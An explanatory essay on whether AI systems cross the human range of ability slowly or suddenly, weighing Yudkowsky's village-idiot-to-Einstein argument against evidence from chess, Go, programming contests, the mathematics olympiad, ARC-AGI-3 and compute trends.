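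The same history can look slow or sudden depending on the starting point. Alexander had once used Go as an example of a sudden jump. In 1997 the best Go program needed a large handicap to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Machines therefore took decades to reach the level of professionals, but only about six months more to beat a top player.

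These cases have two weaknesses as tests of Yudkowsky's view. AI Impacts points out that most of them are board games, and it had not looked closely at arithmetic or poker. They also measure the gap between a beginner and a trained champion, which includes the effects of practice. Comparing people with the same training would show the differences between their brains more clearly.

### Broken rocket cars

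Even if Yudkowsky is right that human brains have nearly the same design, it doesn't follow that engineers could easily turn a machine as able as the dullest person into one as able as Einstein. Katja Grace, who also wrote AI Impacts' studies of chess and Go, explains why with an analogy in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is almost as fast as the slowest car in the yard. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the owner expects the new car to match the fastest of them soon.

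But the slow rocket car is slow because its fuel tank is broken. A mechanic could fix it in an afternoon because the other parts of a fast car are already in place, while turning the homemade car into a rocket car might take two centuries of engineering. Similarly, someone with a severe mental impairment may have almost everything that made Einstein's brain work, apart from a few faulty parts, while an AI with the same test score may have almost none of it. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago without then improving rapidly.

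Evolution gives a reason to expect many slightly broken brains. Every child is born with some new mutations, and a random change to a working machine is more likely to damage it than improve it. Natural selection gradually removes the harmful mutations, and their number settles at the point where the two processes balance:

Average number carried = new harmful mutations per person ÷ share that selection removes each generation

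To use invented numbers, suppose each child has one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and selection removes 1% of such mutations per generation. People will then carry an average of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, of them. If the mutations are spread among people at random, the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. Among 1,000 people, the person with the fewest will carry about 70 and the person with the most about 130.

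People will therefore differ in ability whether it is easy or hard to design a better brain. Grace concludes that these differences are weak evidence of how quickly engineers could improve a machine. This weakens both sides' arguments, since similar brains do not imply fast progress and a wide range of human scores does not imply slow progress. AI Impacts accepts both points.

Grace's argument assumes that harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, and the evidence for that is mixed. In 2018 David Hill and colleagues estimated that common gene variants explain about a quarter of the differences in intelligence test scores, and rarer ones about a third. The rare variants fit her account, since selection keeps harmful mutations rare, but a variant can be rare without being harmful. Grace also notes that human differences would be informative if the damage from a typical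 mutation were about the same size as the improvement from a typical engineering step.

### Three distances

Yudkowsky and his critics often disagree because they are measuring different things.

| Distance | How to measure it | From the least able person to Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Differences in DNA, or in the brain's parts and wiring | Short |
| Performance | Speed, output or chance of winning | Long on many tasks |
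| Engineering effort | The time, money and computing needed to get a machine from one level to the other | Decades in some fields and months in others |

Any of these distances can be short when another is long. A computer program may crash every time it runs even though it differs from a working version by only one character. A programmer who has both versions can fix the error in seconds, while someone who has neither may need years to write the program.

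Yudkowsky's essay is explicitly about "brain-design-distance". Hofstadter was presumably thinking about Einstein's achievements, which are a matter of performance. AI Impacts says it is most interested in the effort needed to build a machine, but its evidence about people mostly concerns performance. Each could be right about the distance they had in mind. The forecast of a sudden jump depends on engineering effort, which nobody can infer from distances in brain design or performance.

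Yudkowsky's picture also implies that intelligence far above Einstein's is possible. Chess gives only limited support for this. In 2020 the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had a rating of 3,558, while the highest human rating is Carlsen's 2,882. Over 2,000 points separate a beginner from Carlsen, so the human range is about three times as wide as the gap between him and the program. But chess may exaggerate how close people are to the top, because it has a ceiling that physics research, as far as anyone knows, does not. With perfect play, chess is probably a draw, in which case even an unlimited mind could not beat an opponent who made no serious mistakes.

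### A scale from mice to Einstein

Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with AI Impacts' evidence. He thought the mutation argument explained why people vary but didn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems vastly larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considered three other explanations.

One possible explanation is that human brains are powerful but badly suited to chess. The brain does complicated calculations to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked so it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She can build a working calculator out of the blocks, but it will be extremely slow even on a fast computer. Perhaps bad chess players use their brains in a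 similarly indirect way, and good players have learned to use theirs more directly.

This explanation would account for how badly some people play. The first complete chess program may have played as well as a human beginner, so little or no chess play falls below the human range. Mice and chimpanzees can't play at all, so we can't use chess ratings to compare the gap between people with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

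But Alexander noticed that driving does not fit. It relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved to handle, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. In 2025, however, researchers at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That was about 20 years after driverless cars first completed a long desert race, in 2005.

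Another possibility is that machines do not have a human level of ability at all. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but copes worse with unusual conditions like ice, and its overall record reflects both. Alexander accepted this but wondered why the mixture so often fell within the human range. A reader of his essay suggested that people only hold contests that either side could win, so nobody matches an accountant against a spreadsheet. This seems right, and it means that lists of crossing times probably omit many of the fastest crossings.

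Alexander's preferred explanation is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even a modest share of the distance between a mouse and Einstein would be a large range. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine starting from zero and gaining four points a year would match the chimpanzee after five years and the village idiot after twelve and a half, but would need another thirty-seven and a half years to match Einstein.

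The numbers are invented, and Alexander had earlier used different ones in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), where chimpanzees scored 30 and the village idiot 60. He looked for a real scale that includes every species and found two candidates. The first is the *encephalization quotient*, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score about 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and people looks larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if you subtract the scores (5 against 2), but smaller if you divide them (3 against 5).

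The other candidate is brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. The largest chimpanzee brain was about 500 cubic centimetres, 550 less than the smallest human brain in the sample. On this scale, the human range is nearly as wide as the gap between people and chimpanzees. But brain size is a poor guide to differences between people. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found in 2015 that its correlation with IQ was about 0.24, which means brain size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ.

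Less reassuringly, Alexander's explanation also suggests that intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design is in place, since evolution took people so far beyond chimpanzees in a few million years. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made larger by adding more fuel. A machine might therefore take a long time to cross a wide human range at a steady pace, but very little time if someone supplied more computing power.

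### Codeforces, the mathematics olympiad and ARC-AGI-3

Recent AI systems have crossed parts of the human range much faster than chess programs did. Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and gives competitors ratings similar to those in chess. OpenAI published these estimates for its own models:

| Model | Announced | Rating | Share of human competitors below it |
|---|---|---|---|
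| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | Less than 5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2,727 | More than 99% |

The last three rows cover only seven months. But percentages don't show how far apart the best people are. Although o3 had passed nearly everyone, it was still almost 1,300 points below the top human ratings of around 4,000. By the usual formula, someone with o3's rating would win only about one contest in 1,500 against a player at that level. In September 2025, another OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main programming contest for university students, where the best human team solved 11. AI systems therefore crossed most of the human range in about two and a half years, though this contest has different rules from Codeforces, and student teams are not necessarily the best programmers in the world.

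The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, shows a similar pattern. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the programs took up to three days on a problem. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and kept to the students' time limit. Five students got full marks that year. Olympiad contestants are all exceptional, so these results cover only the top of the human range. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, gives some idea of the lower part. It solved an average of fewer than two of the 15 problems on an American exam that helps to select olympiad contestants.

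These results settled a bet in Yudkowsky's favor. Neither he nor the AI researcher Paul Christiano had thought AI was likely to win an olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025, but Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky later agreed that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but added that it still took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He did not withdraw his claim about how far intelligence can exceed the human level.

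ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general intelligence than either contest does. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The best AI model at release scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

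The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The first figure is better for comparing models because the foundation uses the same harness for all of them. The gap between the two scores shows how much performance can depend on such aids.

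ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly, but since people solve every game, the scores mostly show how close machines have come to ordinary human performance. They cannot show how long a machine would take to cross the human range from there to the level of the best game player.

### Computing, money and data

If the width of the human range alone determined crossing times, chess and programming would be hard to compare, but their ratings suggest roughly similar widths. Machines took 49 years to gain about 2,000 points in one and less than two years to gain over 2,300 in the other. A simple formula helps to explain how this could happen:

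Years to cross = width of the range ÷ (points gained per doubling of computing × doublings per year)

Suppose the range is 2,000 points wide and each doubling of computing adds 80 points. A machine needs 25 doublings to cross it. If computing doubles every two years, as it roughly did for decades when chips improved and budgets stayed level, that takes 50 years. If it doubles every six months, crossing the same range takes twelve and a half years. The 80-point figure is invented, and real gains per doubling vary between tasks and tend to shrink near the top.

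The faster pace depends on spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least two doublings a year. Chips did not improve that fast, so companies had to buy many more. If investors stopped paying for this growth, machines would cross the next human range more slowly, even if it were no wider than the last.

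Chess programs also gained from faster computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins in 1984 with a program rated 1,631, running on a chip at four million cycles a second. By 2005, when a program passed the best humans, its chip ran 300 times as fast and also did more work per cycle. Programs gained at least 1,200 rating points in those 21 years. By Moravec's figures, they had gained only about 830 in the previous 27 years, so the pace varied even within chess.

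This progress required better methods as well as faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares an old version of the program Stockfish with a newer one, and attributes 30 to 50% of the improvement to computing power and the rest to better methods. Both versions were already superhuman, so the shares may have been different when programs were weaker. Better methods made a more dramatic difference in Go. The AlphaGo that first beat a professional ran on more than 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, while the version that beat Ke Jie less than two years later ran on a single machine.

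Training data can affect how quickly a machine passes through the human range. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. That text contains plenty of human skill, so the models quickly reach something like human performance, but imitation alone gives them little guidance on how to do better than the best writers. AlphaZero learned from its own games instead of human ones, so this limit didn't apply to it.

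In programming and olympiad mathematics, a model can first learn from human solutions, then practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This probably helps explain why models improved so fast at these tasks. Progress may be slower in fields like management or historical research, where answers are hard to check and feedback can take years.

AlphaZero also shows that the time a system takes to cross the human range depends on whether one counts only its training or also the research behind it. Its training took a day, but researchers had been working on chess programs for about 60 years before anyone could run it. A future system might likewise pass through the whole human range during one training run, even if people needed decades of research to design it. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves, because AI research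 would no longer go at a human pace.

### Can minds stand in a single line?

The arguments about a village idiot, Einstein and a chimpanzee all depend on the assumption that minds can be ranked by intelligence. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which builds on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Schneider describes "savant" systems, which far surpass people at some things and fail at others that most adults find easy. She warns that anyone who expects AI to resemble a normal person before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

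Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and they argue that no neutral method can decide how much each should count. The problem appears even with two abilities and invented scores:

| | Mathematics | Everyday planning | Average | Average if planning counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
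| Machine | 90 | 20 | 55 | 43 |
| Person | 40 | 60 | 50 | 53 |

The machine is ahead on the first average and behind on the second. Neither average is wrong, so there is no single date on which a machine like this overtakes people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even a claim of exponential growth in intelligence requires a scale for the vertical axis.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no change, but an image-recognition program misidentifies the object. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that people lack intelligence.

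Their objection is convincing against a precise ranking, but it doesn't rule out some rough ones. A mind that is better than another at everything ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Most reasonable weightings may agree even when it isn't better at everything. A mouse has a better sense of smell than a person, but few people would conclude that the two can't be ranked by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

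A forecast about one ability also still makes sense, since a rating in chess or programming does not require an overall scale. A forecast about all abilities is harder to state, because machines passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess around 2006 and at Go in 2017, and still cannot match skilled people at many kinds of manual work. Measured ability by ability, machines have been crossing the human range for about 80 years, so no jump from January 1 to January 2 could cover all of it.

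A sudden jump could still happen near the end if many of a machine's remaining weaknesses have the same cause, such as a poor memory for what it did earlier in a long task. Removing that cause would improve many abilities at once. Such a machine would be more like Grace's rocket car with the broken fuel tank than the homemade car, and her analogy would then favour Yudkowsky's forecast. In one small example, better management of what GPT-6 Astra kept in view raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9% without any change to the model itself. That was only one test, and the evidence for a shared weakness would be much stronger if one such change also helped with planning, research and other long tasks that have little in common with the games.
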